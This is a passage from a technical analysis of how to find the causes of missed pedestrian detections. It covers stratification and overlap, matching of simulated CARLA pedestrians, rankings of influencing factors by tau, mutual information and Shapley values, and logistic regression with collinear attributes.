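Narrower bins solve this problem but soon leave too few people in each. Five bands of distance, four of occlusion, three of light and three of size make 180 strata. The 591 children that Li and colleagues labelled would average about three per stratum, and in practice some strata would hold many children and others none. Even with 20 daytime and 20 night pedestrians in a stratum, and a miss rate near 30%, the standard error of the difference between day and night miss rates is about 14 percentage points. Combining many such strata reduces the error, but a stratum with only daytime or only night pedestrians adds nothing to the comparison.

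Empty strata violate the overlap condition, which requires that pedestrians with and without the attribute both occur at the same values of the other attributes. Suppose that 300 of the far night pedestrians in the worked example stand beyond 80 m, where the daytime recordings contain nobody. The standardisation formula requires a daytime miss rate beyond 80 m, which the data cannot provide. The analyst can leave those 300 people out, but the result then describes only the remaining 1,700, and darkness may matter most for the people left out. A single wide stratum for everyone beyond 30 m would hide the problem, because the calculation would still return a number.

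Collecting more data can sometimes restore overlap, for example by recording country roads by day and city streets at night, but in other cases it can't. Gilroy and colleagues note that nobody in their benchmark can be more than 90% occluded with the head still visible, because the head alone takes up too much of the body. For people that heavily occluded, the effect of also hiding the head can't be estimated from any set of photographs.

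Analysts therefore have to balance the confounding left within wide strata against the number of pedestrians lost from narrow ones. Matching uses the narrowest possible strata, each containing one pedestrian with the attribute and the most similar pedestrian without it.

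## Can matching similar pedestrians expose a false cause?

With matching, the analyst doesn't have to choose any bins. Gannamaneni and colleagues used this method to check two apparent weaknesses of a network in simulated street scenes. The network outlined some of the simulator's human figures much less accurately than others, which could be because those figures were hard to recognise or because they appeared in harder situations. They concluded that one of the two weakest figures was hard to recognise in itself and the other was not. Their evidence is fairly strong for the first conclusion and much weaker for the second.

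### The simulated pedestrians

The scenes came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) had modified it to record which 3D figure was used for each pedestrian in an image. The 26 figures, which CARLA calls assets, were 20 adults and six children, each with its own number. A simulated car drove through a small town with narrow roads, among 150 pedestrians and 30 other vehicles. The weather and daylight were always the same, so neither could confound the comparison.

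The matching study used 7,394 images containing 24,424 pedestrian entries, with a person counted once for each image they appear in. The network, DeepLabv3+, assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, rather than drawing boxes. Within each pedestrian's box, the researchers calculated the IoU between the pixels the network labelled as pedestrian and the pixels that really belonged to one. The scores therefore measure how well the network outlines people, which is related to missed detections but not the same.

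The researchers had also trained the network on these 7,394 images, so scores on new images could differ. In the 2021 study, some assets scored better on training images than on test images, while others scored worse.

### How the pairing works

Five attributes of each entry go into the matching: distance from the car, the visible share of the body, the number of pixels the person fills, the area of the box, and the position of its left edge in the image. The asset is the attribute under test, so it is left out. The five attributes have different units, so the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. The dissimilarity of two pedestrians x and y is then the ordinary straight-line distance between their rescaled values:

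d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²]

To compare two assets, the algorithm pairs each entry in the smaller slice with its nearest neighbour, the entry in the larger slice with the lowest d. It drops pairs with d above 0.2. It then subtracts one IoU from the other in each remaining pair and averages the results to get the matched difference. The raw difference is the mean IoU of one whole slice minus the mean IoU of the other.

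Suppose an asset 9 pedestrian is 40 m away and 60% visible, leaving aside the other three attributes. One asset 4 pedestrian is at 38 m and 65% visible, and another is at 20 m and fully visible. If 100 m counts as 1 on the distance scale, the dissimilarities are √(0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.05 and √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45, so the algorithm picks the pedestrian at 38 m. If that pedestrian has an IoU of 0.43 and the asset 9 pedestrian has 0.40, the pair contributes a difference of 0.03. When the raw difference is large but the matched difference is close to zero, the two slices probably scored differently because they contain different situations.

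The researchers chose this method because examining every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, and they judged that rendering new scenes would take too many resources even in a simulator. The matched partner they call a "counterfactual" is another pedestrian already in the data. A strict counterfactual would be the same pedestrian in the same scene with a different figure, which requires rendering the scene again.

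### Do similar pedestrians get similar scores?

Matching helps only if the recorded attributes are related to the score. To check this, the researchers paired entries across the whole table and measured the standard deviation of the IoU differences. It was about 0.35 for random pairs. Matching on a single attribute lowered it by up to 13%, and adding more attributes lowered it further, but by less each time.

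The attributes are informative, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. From the narrowing, the researchers roughly estimated that the known attributes shift IoU by about 0.2, which would leave a standard deviation of around 0.3 between matched pedestrians. The check may also overstate how much the attributes explain, because it allowed any other entry as a partner. A pedestrian's nearest neighbour may sometimes have been the same person in the next image, with the same pose and background.

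The matching does not include contrast, pose or background. Gannamaneni's Lamarr Institute article on the 2021 work, *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, gives location, contrast and occlusion as an example of attributes that may together cause a weakness that seems to come from only one of them.

### Two weak assets with different results

The researchers compared assets 9 and 23, which had the lowest average IoU, with each of the four highest-scoring assets. A positive difference means the weak asset scored lower.

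| Compared with | Asset 9, raw | Asset 9, matched | Asset 23, raw | Asset 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Asset 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Asset 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Asset 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Random pairing gave differences within about 0.01 of the raw ones, so pairing alone did not produce the change.

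For asset 9, most of the gap disappeared. The researchers concluded that asset 9 was not itself a weakness and that its average was low because its pedestrians were difficult for other reasons. For asset 23, every gap grew by 0.03 to 0.06. Asset 23 had evidently appeared in somewhat easier situations than the strong assets, and this had hidden part of its disadvantage. The researchers considered asset 23 a likely weakness of the network.

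The four results for each asset are not independent, because they all use the same entries for the weak asset. Each comparison covers the situations where the asset with fewer entries appeared. Asset 9 has fewer entries than assets 4, 24 and 26, but more than asset 8, so the comparison with asset 8 covers asset 8's situations and the other three cover asset 9's. The paper calls all four matched differences negligible, but the one with asset 8 is still about a third of the raw gap. Asset 9 may be slightly harder to outline in situations like asset 8's, or the difference may be chance.

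### What the unmatched pedestrians reveal

Some pedestrians in the larger slice are never anyone's nearest neighbour. The researchers put these pedestrians in a residual subset and the rest of the larger slice in a paired subset. This division depends only on the five attributes, not on how well the network performed.

| Slice divided | Matched with | Mean IoU, paired subset | Mean IoU, residual subset |
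|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 4 | Asset 9 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Asset 24 | Asset 9 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Asset 26 | Asset 9 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Asset 9 | Asset 8 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The network did badly on asset 4 pedestrians who resembled those of asset 9, and much better on the rest of asset 4. In the last row, it did much better on asset 9 pedestrians who resembled those of asset 8 than on the rest of asset 9. So each slice contains a group of difficult pedestrians, and asset 9 has more of them.

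This affects what training data a team should add. The researchers argue that more images of asset 9 in general would help little. The training set already had about as many entries for asset 9 as for assets 4 and 24, and far fewer for asset 8, which scored much higher. Adding images of the difficult situations would make more sense, whichever figure appears in them. For asset 23, which had half as many entries as asset 26, the researchers suggest that more data could help.

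They recommend looking for the real cause in the residual subset of asset 9, which has a mean IoU of 0.39, but they don't identify that cause. The next step would be to compare distance, visibility and size between the two subsets. The residual subset doesn't contain only unusual pedestrians, since someone can end up there because another pedestrian was a slightly closer match.

The advice about asset 23 is also less certain than the matched gap suggests. *Semantic Concept Testing* found that asset 8 did about as well as asset 26 despite having far fewer training examples, so having few examples does not by itself make an asset hard to detect. We cannot tell from a matched gap whether asset 23 is hard to detect because it has too few examples or would be hard to detect with any number of them, for example because its clothes resemble the background.

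*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes a related point about comparing a model's performance between groups of people. Once two groups have the same mix of inputs, a very poor model that ignores group membership performs equally on both, as would the best possible model. Equal performance after matching therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned all it could. Assets 4 and 9 may score equally badly in some situations because those situations are rare in the training set, in which case more images of those situations would improve both scores.

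### Matching may have removed part of the effect

Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded attributes could hide further weaknesses. They do not discuss the problems described in the rest of this analysis, which follow from the study's design and published figures.

Pixel count and visibility may mediate the asset's effect. A figure's height and build affect how many pixels it fills, and a parked car hides more of a short figure than of a tall one. CARLA's children are about half as tall as its adults, so at the same distance they fill roughly a quarter as many pixels. Matching a child with an adult who fills the same number of pixels removes whatever harm the child's small size does. The matched difference is only a direct effect, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the asset makes no difference. The 2021 paper warned that age might predict performance in the simulator mostly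 because of physical size.

This problem is more serious because the simulator placed pedestrians at random on a set of pavement locations. If it also chose the asset for each location at random, asset 9's locations would not be systematically farther away or behind more obstacles than asset 4's. The two assets would then differ in the matched attributes only by chance or because of their bodies. If their bodies cause the difference, the raw gap of 0.16 to 0.18 is a better estimate of the asset's total effect than the matched gap near zero.

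Chance is also a realistic explanation. With 150 pedestrians and 26 assets, each asset would appear about six times in a recording. One pedestrian that happened to stay far from the car could supply many similar entries. Comparing the assets' average height and distance would help separate the two explanations.

### How close are the pairs?

The cut-off of 0.2 is looser than it sounds, especially for small pedestrians. The researchers kept people up to a distance of 100, presumably in metres, and boxes of up to 100,000 square pixels. If the rescaled attributes cover these ranges, a 20 m difference in distance is enough to reach the cut-off by itself. But the box of a pedestrian 110 px tall is only about 3,800 square pixels larger than a box 50 px tall with the same proportions, a difference of 0.04 on the scale.

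The simulated camera's image was 1,920 px wide with a 90° field of view, which gives a focal length of 960 px. An adult 1.7 m tall is then 109 px tall in the image at 15 m and 49 px at 33 m. If two such adults, one at each distance, are fully visible and in the same part of the image, their dissimilarity is only about 0.19. The algorithm would pair them if it found no closer match, even though the nearer one covers more than four times as many pixels.

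Most pairs are probably much closer than this, since each slice has hundreds of entries. But the study does not report how many pairs it dropped or how close the remaining pairs were, so it's unclear how well the matching balanced distance and size. A common check is to compare each attribute's average between the two sides after matching. Rescaling the logarithm of box area, instead of the area itself, would give more weight to size differences among small pedestrians.

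### How many different partners were there?

The algorithm can use the same partner any number of times, and the published averages show that it must have done so often for asset 9. Asset 9's mean IoU is at least 0.391, the mean of its lower-scoring subset. Asset 4's mean is 0.163 higher, so it is at least 0.554. Asset 4's paired subset has a mean of 0.412 and its residual subset has a mean of 0.599, so the paired subset can hold at most 24% of asset 4's pedestrians.

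Assets 4 and 9 have similar numbers of entries, so each asset 4 pedestrian used as a partner was matched to about four asset 9 pedestrians on average, or more. If the two slices had the same mix of attributes and independent entries, more than half of asset 4's pedestrians would normally have served as partners. The low share suggests that the overlap problem occurred again, with asset 9 often appearing with attribute values that were rare for asset 4.

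The study gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation can estimate the effect of reusing partners. The average asset has about 940 entries, so the calculation assumes 900 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3. If those pairs use only 220 different partners, each equally often, the 95% interval for the matched difference is about ±0.03. With 900 different partners, it would be about ±0.02.

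Even ±0.03 is too narrow if many entries show the same person in successive images. If the 220 partners were only 22 people, each appearing in ten nearly identical images, the interval would grow to about ±0.09. The gap of 0.22 to 0.24 for asset 23 would still be well above zero. For asset 9, the data would be consistent with no effect or with one of several hundredths. The analyst could calculate proper intervals by repeating the whole matching many times on random draws of complete recordings, which keeps images of the same person together.

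### Complete misses are left out

Removing every entry with an IoU of zero creates selection bias, which is the most important limitation for anyone studying missed pedestrians. If one asset causes more complete misses than another, the matched difference can't show it.

As an invented example, suppose the network completely misses 30% of asset 9 pedestrians and 10% of asset 4 pedestrians in the same situations, and every other pedestrian has an IoU of 0.45. With the complete misses excluded, the matched difference is zero. With them included, the average IoU is 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315 for asset 9 and 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 for asset 4, so asset 9 is worse by 0.09. The published result therefore does not rule out asset 9 as a cause of missed pedestrians. The gap for asset 23 could also be larger or smaller once the misses are included.

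The data also have two smaller problems. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that the sensor they added to CARLA could fail to register pedestrians with only a few visible pixels, so some of the most heavily occluded people may be missing from the table. They also note that the IoU can be wrong when pedestrians overlap, because the box around one person may contain part of another. A person the network missed entirely could then score above zero because of a neighbour's correctly labelled pixels.

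An analyst could apply the same matching to missed detections by keeping all annotated pedestrians and recording 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The matched difference would then be a difference in miss rates. Suppose that in 60 of 500 pairs the detector misses only the asset 9 pedestrian, and in 20 it misses only the partner. The matched miss rate is then (60 − 20) / 500 = 8 percentage points higher for asset 9. Pairs in which the detector finds both people or misses both contribute zero to this difference.

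### From simulated to real images

Real images don't come with a complete list of each pedestrian's attributes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text descriptions, to label attributes such as age or clothing colour. A search algorithm called SliceLine then finds combinations of these labels for which the network makes many errors, and a further step adjusts the error rates to account for wrong labels.

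The paper argues that slices found this way are useful because developers can collect more data for them. But correcting wrong labels does not separate correlated attributes, so a slice could have a high error rate because it contains more of the difficult situations, which is the reason the researchers gave for asset 9. As a second step, a team could apply matching to each weak slice before paying for more data.

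Labelling errors would make this harder than in the simulator. The 2025 paper reports that CLIP did worse on pedestrians in street scenes than on portraits, and attributes this to complex poses, low light and heavy occlusion. The labels would therefore be least reliable for the people detectors often miss, and some pairs matched as similar would not be. Matching also tests one attribute at a time, so a team with a long list of possible causes must first choose which to test.

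## What do rankings of influencing factors measure?

A team with many possible causes can start by ranking them by how closely each is associated with misses. Studies that do this call the candidates influencing factors. Some factors are attributes, such as distance, and others are measurements of the image, such as contrast. The usual tools are Kendall's tau, mutual information, and Shapley values for a random forest that predicts misses. These tools can put different factors first, even for the same detector and the same pedestrians.

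### Scoring each factor separately

Kendall's tau compares pedestrians in pairs. Suppose five people stand at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m, and the detector misses those at 30 and 50 m. Six of the ten pairs contain one detected person and one missed person. The missed person is farther away in five of these pairs and nearer in one. The other four pairs are ties, because both people have the same outcome. Tau is the number of pairs in which distance and detection rise together, minus the number in which one rises as the other falls, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4. The usual correction for ties divides by √(10 × 6) instead of 10, which gives −0.52.

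A yes-or-no outcome produces so many ties that tau can't get close to 1 or −1. In a large test set where the detector misses half of the people, and every missed person is farther away than every detected one, tau corrected for ties is only about −0.71. A tau of 0.3 is therefore a stronger association than it sounds.

Tau also measures only steady trends. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people seen from the side and 20% of people seen from the front or back, and the two groups are equally large. As the heading angle goes from −180° to 180°, the miss rate rises and falls twice, and tau is zero. Mutual information does register this pattern. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome Y from knowing the factor X:

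I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, measured here in bits. Before we know the heading, the miss rate is 30% and the entropy is 0.88 bits. Once we know it, the entropy is 0.97 bits for people seen from the side and 0.72 for the others, for an average of 0.85. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.03 bits. It has no sign, so it doesn't show which headings are harder.

Both tools score each factor separately, so two nearly interchangeable factors get nearly the same score. If all pedestrians were equally tall, distance would determine the angle a person fills in the camera's view. Distance and angular size would then have the same mutual information with misses, and tau values of equal size and opposite sign. A ranking would list them as two strong factors, although one acts through the other. Something similar probably happens with hidden body parts. Khoshkdahan and colleagues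 also expressed their miss-rate gaps as Cohen's h, a standardised difference between two rates. The average was about 0.55 for both ankles and knees, and 0.10 to 0.15 for parts of the head. Ankles and knees are often hidden together, so their high scores may largely describe the same people.

### Predicting misses from all factors together

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts pedestrians by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are more than 32 m away, and ends with a prediction. The trees differ because each one learns from a random sample of pedestrians and considers a random selection of factors at each question. The forest uses only the table of factors, not the image, so it models the detector's record rather than the detector itself.

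Shapley values divide one prediction among the factors. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when we know only the factors in the set S. With K factors in all, the Shapley value of factor k is

φₖ = Σ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain k. This is the average change in the prediction when we learn factor k, taken over every order in which we could learn the factors. The values for one pedestrian add up to the difference between that pedestrian's prediction and the average prediction. To rank the factors, analysts usually average the absolute Shapley values over many pedestrians.

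To calculate v(S), the analyst has to fill in values for the factors not in S. Marginal sampling takes these values from any pedestrians in the data, while conditional sampling takes them only from pedestrians who resemble this one in the factors in S.

In an invented example, half of the pedestrians are far away. In the image, 90% of the far pedestrians and 10% of the near ones are small. A forest predicts a miss rate of 40% for small pedestrians and 10% for larger ones, and does not use distance. The table shows how the two methods explain its prediction for a pedestrian who is both far and small.

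| | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction knowing nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Knowing only distance | 25% | 37% |
| Knowing only size | 40% | 40% |
| Knowing both | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value of distance | 0 points | 6 points |
| Shapley value of size | 15 points | 9 points |

A far person has a 90% chance of being small, which gives 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%. The Shapley value of distance is the average of 37 − 25 = 12 and 40 − 40 = 0.

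Marginal sampling shows which factors the forest uses, but it can combine values that never occur together, and the forest's predictions for such combinations mean little. Cao and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian 45 m away who is assigned the laser point count of a nearby truck. The truck has hundreds of points, which is impossible for a pedestrian at that distance. Conditional sampling avoids these combinations but credits distance with part of the prediction, even though the forest doesn't use distance.

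Neither method gives the effect of distance. Suppose the real detector behaves like this forest, and that distance affects size with no confounder between them. Moving people from near to far then raises the miss rate from 13% to 37%, so the total effect of distance is 24 percentage points, while its direct effect is zero. The conditional Shapley value of distance is −6 points for near people and +6 for far ones. The difference of 12 points matches neither effect.

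The result also depends on which forest the analyst trains. A second forest might start from 10% and add 15 points for being far and another 15 for being small. It would make the same predictions as the first for the 90% of pedestrians who are either far and small or near and large. But the marginal values for our far, small pedestrian would change from 0 and 15 points to 7.5 each. The conditional values would change less, from 6 and 9 to 7.5 each.

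### The first forest ranking for camera detectors

In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) introduced the combination of a random forest and Shapley values for this purpose. They ran three detectors (SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) on 36,000 nuScenes images and described each object within 50 m using 22 factors. About a quarter of the objects were pedestrians, and more than half were cars.

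Two rankings of the factors gave different results. The simpler one used the difference in recall between the best and worst groups of objects for each factor. Box size came first, with recall rising from 0% for the smallest boxes to almost 90% for larger ones. In the Shapley ranking for RetinaNet, occlusion and object class came first. The simpler ranking depends only on the two extreme groups, even if few objects belong to them, while the Shapley ranking averages over all kinds of objects. Box size also overlaps with distance and object class, so part of its Shapley value can go to them.

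Ponn and colleagues knew that correlated factors would make the Shapley values less certain, so they tried to predict each factor from the others. They dropped those that were easy to predict, unless the forest became much less accurate without them, which left 15 factors. They dropped a yes-or-no label for night, for example, because the time of day largely determines it. Darkness is still present in the data, so any harm from it now counts towards time of day, along with the effects of anything else that changes with the hour, such as traffic. Ponn and colleagues warn that the remaining factors are still correlated and that their Shapley values are therefore uncertain.

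The forest for RetinaNet correctly predicted whether the detector would find an object in 82.6% of cases. Always predicting "found" would have been right in 69% of cases, so the factors help predict misses. But the forest failed to predict 27.4% of the misses, which suggests that the table left out other causes.

Even this accuracy may be an overestimate. The researchers trained the forest on 70% of the images and tested it on the rest. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds, and they used one image per second from each camera. If they divided the images at random, the same parked car could appear almost unchanged in both the training and test images. When Cao and colleagues tested their own model, they prevented this by keeping all images from a scene in the same part.

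The ranking covers all object classes, so object class ranks high partly because cars are much easier to detect than pedestrians. That difference can't explain why a detector misses one adult and finds another.

### Could rare training data explain the ranking?

A factor may be associated with misses because the detector saw too few examples of it in training. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, tried to rule out this explanation. They examined 21 factors and six networks on simulated street scenes from the German project KI Absicherung, and five of the networks on real images from CityPersons. They judged nine factors to be performance-limiting: occlusion, distance, box height, crowdedness, fog, wetness, and edge strength measured separately in the whole image, around the pedestrian, and in the background.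 Occlusion had the strongest effect.

That order depends partly on which pedestrians they included. They left out everyone beyond 50 m because they considered distance an established cause and wanted to see the effects of the other factors more clearly. This is a sensible way to study occlusion, but it weakens the correlation between distance and recall. If the miss rate rose by half a percentage point per metre, it would vary by 25 points over the first 50 m and by 50 points over the first 100 m. Occlusion may therefore rank above distance partly because the range of occlusion was less restricted.

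Under their rule, a factor counts only if recall is strongly related to it and the relationship does not follow how often each value occurs in the training data. They judged this by eye from graphs that showed recall and training frequency together. This let them include the strength of edges around the pedestrian, even though it had a low correlation coefficient. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), the thesis from the same project, reports that recall was about 50% lower where these edges were weakest, although such weak edges were common in training. In the simulated images, recall fell again for very strong edges. A coefficient that measures a steady trend can easily be low for a curve that rises and then falls.

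Judging by eye also makes the result hard to reproduce. Smajić used the same datasets, networks and factors as Bayzidi and colleagues but accepted 16 factors instead of nine. One of the extra seven was the entropy of the pixels inside the box, a measure of how varied they are. Smajić's thesis lists it among the four most harmful factors. Smajić also counted a pedestrian as detected at an IoU of only 0.25, but this looser overlap threshold is unlikely to explain so large a disagreement.

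A more basic problem is that the rule can reject a real cause, because conditions that are hard for a detector are often rare on the road. Smajić rejected lens flare because too few training images contained it, although recall and precision together were lower at three of the four flare levels in the graph. Bayzidi and colleagues recognise this problem and advise adding training images of the rejected factors and testing again before ruling them out.

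The rule can also accept a factor that has no effect. In the simulated images, detectors did worst under a clear sky and slightly better under full cloud, although full cloud was much rarer in training. Rarity therefore can't explain the difference, so the type of sky satisfies the rule. But Smajić suspects that other factors that accompany the type of sky are responsible. The low sun and hard shadows of some clear days could be one example. The rule excludes only rarity as an explanation, so it can't show whether a confounder is responsible.

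Training frequency is also difficult to measure. The graphs show how common each value is by itself, but fog and crowds can both be common while crowds in fog are rare. The CityPersons networks started from weights trained on the simulated scenes, so the frequencies in CityPersons describe only part of their training.

A better test is to change the training data. When George and colleagues added night images, much of the gap between day and night closed. If a gap remains however many images are added, it probably has another cause.

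### One detector, two different rankings

Kuznietsov and colleagues tested three camera detectors and three LiDAR detectors on nuScenes and, unlike Ponn and colleagues, ranked factors for pedestrians alone. The tools agreed well for all three camera detectors, but not for one of the LiDAR detectors. The table lists the leading factors for missed detections, where "posture" means whether someone is moving, standing, or sitting or lying down.

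| Detectors | Mutual information | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D, MonoDIS, SpatialDETR (camera) | Distance, angular size, occlusion | Distance, angular size, occlusion |
| Megvii, TransFusion-L (LiDAR) | Posture, speed, occlusion | Occlusion, speed, posture, angular size |
| PointPillars (LiDAR) | Posture, speed, occlusion | Length of the person's box, distance, location |

For the camera detectors, the agreement among the three tools makes it more credible that these factors matter, but distance and angular size are nearly the same factor. The tools also used the same pedestrians, so they would share any confounding. As expected, they differed on heading, which had fairly high mutual information but not a high tau. This suggests a relationship that doesn't consistently rise or fall.

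Posture, speed and occlusion had high mutual information with PointPillars' misses, but low Shapley values. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that some factors influence misses differently in combination with others. Interchangeable factors could also explain part of the difference. A walking person's box is often longer than a standing person's because of the stride, so a forest could use length in place of posture or speed. The influence of movement would then appear in the Shapley value for length.

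Wind direction and dew point also had a moderate influence in the PointPillars forest. Neither is likely to cause missed pedestrians directly. The weather readings stayed the same throughout each 20-second scene, and the test data had only 150 scenes. An unusual combination of readings can therefore identify a particular scene, along with its street, crowd and parked cars. A forest that uses the readings in this way could rank weather highly even if weather had no effect.

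Weather could also rank low even if it has an effect. Visibility in the data never fell below 6.3 km, while haze usually means visibility below 4 km and fog below 0.5 km. Rain never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour, and heavy rain starts at about 6 mm per hour. The lowest temperature was 21.7°C. Weather's low rank is therefore not evidence about the effects of snow, fog or heavy rain.

Kuznietsov and colleagues used conditional sampling so that the Shapley values would reflect the data more than the particular forest. They still warn of the Rashomon effect, in which several models can predict equally well while relying on the factors in different ways, as the two invented forests above do. An analyst can check for it by training several forests of similar accuracy and comparing their rankings. If length comes first in one and speed in another, the data don't determine which matters more.

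### Recent rankings

Two studies from 2026 show how much a ranking depends on the range of the data and on which other factors are in the model. Cao and colleagues trained boosted trees, a relative of the random forest, to predict which of their two detectors would find an object. Across all objects, the number of laser points ranked first, followed by distance and object class. When they compared objects only within the same distance zone, a different factor ranked first in every zone.

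| Distance zone | Leading factor | Share of total importance in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | Number of laser points | 36% |
| 10–30 m | Object class | 23% |
| 30–50 m | Box volume | 34% |
| Over 50 m | Distance | 40% |

Distance ranked only fourth in the nearest zone, where it can vary by at most 10 m. The order within each zone stayed almost the same with conditional sampling, so it doesn't depend on one way of calculating Shapley values. The leading factors in the nearest zone and beyond 50 m were also the same for every pair of detectors tested. But the study covers all kinds of objects, and the model predicts disagreement between two sensors as well as misses by both. The model also has no factors for light or weather.

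In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) applied tau, mutual information and a random forest to five LiDAR detectors tested on cars in snow. Detection improved as snowfall became heavier. The number of laser points on the car and the car's distance were the leading factors on their own dataset, WADS-3D, each with a tau of about 0.3 in magnitude. Snowfall had an importance below 0.03, which might suggest that it hardly matters.

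The researchers then removed the points that came from falling snow and ran the detectors again. Average precision rose by 6.72% on average, so falling snow had been harming detection. Cars in heavier snow also had more laser points on them, with a correlation of 0.82 between snowfall level and average point count. Yang and Bos think this is because snow lying on a car makes it larger and reflects the laser better. Snow would then harm detection while it falls and help once it settles. The forest included point count as a separate factor, so the help from settled snow could count as the influence of points rather than snow.

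The two results are not exactly comparable, because average precision also depends on false alarms and the forest predicted only misses. On a second dataset, with fewer snow points and a coarser LiDAR, removing the snow made almost no difference. It is also unclear whether settled snow would help with pedestrians, who are smaller and keep moving. The authors plan to study this.

### Using a ranking

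A ranking can be useful for prediction even when none of its factors is a cause. If a forest predicts misses well on scenes outside its training data, a team can use it to choose difficult test scenes or to estimate how often the detector will fail on a similar route. But the predictions may fail if the team changes the route, the camera or the detector, because the correlations they depend on may change.

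A ranking provides a shortlist of possible causes. Nearly interchangeable factors should be one entry, and factors that hardly varied in the data should stay on the list despite a low rank. The next step is to estimate each factor's effect while the others stay the same, usually with regression, or to change the factor directly. For the camera detectors that Kuznietsov and colleagues tested, the shortlist would have distance and angular size as one entry, occlusion as another, and bad weather as a third, though its effect could not be tested with the data. The ranking does not estimate how many of the missed pedestrians a longer lens would help detect.

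## What can regression separate, and does a controlled change agree?

Regression estimates how detection changes with one attribute while the other attributes in the model are held constant. It handles sparse data better than stratification because it assumes that one formula applies to every combination of values, including those with few people. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, Feng and Zhou applied regression to 52,211 people and vehicles. Size mattered most by far, and brightness mattered about three times as much for an ordinary camera as for event cameras. They then artificially darkened identical scenes. Low light again harmed the ordinary camera more, but most of the harm came after the light fell below an eighth of its original level, a threshold that a single regression coefficient can't show.

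### Reading a coefficient

Detection is a yes-or-no outcome, so the usual choice is logistic regression. If p is the probability that the detector finds a pedestrian, a model with three attributes is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × brightness + β₃ × speed

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of detection. A detector that finds 80% of people has odds of 4. The left side of the equation is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The software picks the coefficients that make the recorded detections and misses most probable.

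Analysts often take the logarithm of size and brightness, so that doubling either one counts the same at any starting value. They then rescale each attribute to have a standard deviation of one. The coefficient β₂ is the change in log-odds when log brightness rises by one standard deviation while size and speed stay the same.

A coefficient of +0.30 multiplies the odds of detection by e^0.30, or about 1.35. If the detector finds 50% of people, the odds rise from 1 to 1.35 and the detection rate rises to about 57%. If it already finds 95%, the odds rise from 19 to 25.6 and the rate rises only to about 96%, but this removes a quarter of the misses.

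Like a factor's rank, a coefficient depends on the range of the data. In recordings made only at night, one standard deviation of brightness is a small change, so the coefficient shrinks even though the detector responds to light as before.

### Choosing what goes into the model

As with stratification, the analyst should include confounders and leave out mediators, unless the aim is to estimate a direct effect. Causal graphs give formal rules for this choice, but its consequences can be hard to see in a table of coefficients. For example, in a model with distance, size and time of day, the coefficient for time of day may be close to a total effect, while the coefficient for distance is only a direct effect because the model includes size.

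Adding an attribute to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when the added attribute is neither a confounder nor a mediator. Suppose a detector finds 90% of large pedestrians and 30% of small ones by day, and darkness lowers the log-odds of detection by 1 in both groups. The night rates are then 77% and 14%. If half the pedestrians are large, both by day and at night, the overall rate falls from 60% to 45%, a drop of only 0.6 in log-odds. The darkness coefficient is therefore −1 with size in the model and −0.6 without it, and both values are correct.

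A change in a coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the added attribute explains part of the effect. Detection rates are easier to compare. The analyst can use the fitted model to predict each pedestrian's chance of detection in the light and in the dark, then average the differences. In this example the average is a drop of 15 percentage points, whether or not the model includes size.

### Attributes that are nearly interchangeable

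When two attributes rise and fall together, a problem called collinearity, regression has little information for telling them apart. The variance inflation factor measures the loss:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of an attribute's variation that the other attributes predict. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.95, R² is about 0.90 and the VIF is 10.3. The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 3.2, so the analyst would need ten times as many pedestrians to get the same precision. (The formula is exact for linear regression and a good guide for logistic regression.)

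The correlation between distance and pixel height easily reaches this level. With one lens, pixel height depends only on distance and stature. Suppose 30% of the pedestrians are children 1.1 m tall and the rest are adults 1.7 m tall, which gives log stature a standard deviation of 0.2. If log distance has a standard deviation of 0.6 and is unrelated to stature, its correlation with log pixel height is −0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.2²) = −0.95. Among adults alone, log stature might have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The correlation is then −0.997, and the standard error is 12 times as large as it would be if distance and pixel height were uncorrelated.

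Once pixel height is in the model, only differences in stature separate distance from size. The distance coefficient therefore comes largely from comparing adults far away with children closer to the car, so it also includes the effect of anything else that makes children harder to detect. Removing either attribute makes the standard error smaller, but the remaining coefficient then combines the effects of distance and size. Recording with two lenses of different focal lengths would separate distance from size without relying on comparisons between adults and children.

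### Effects that depend on another attribute

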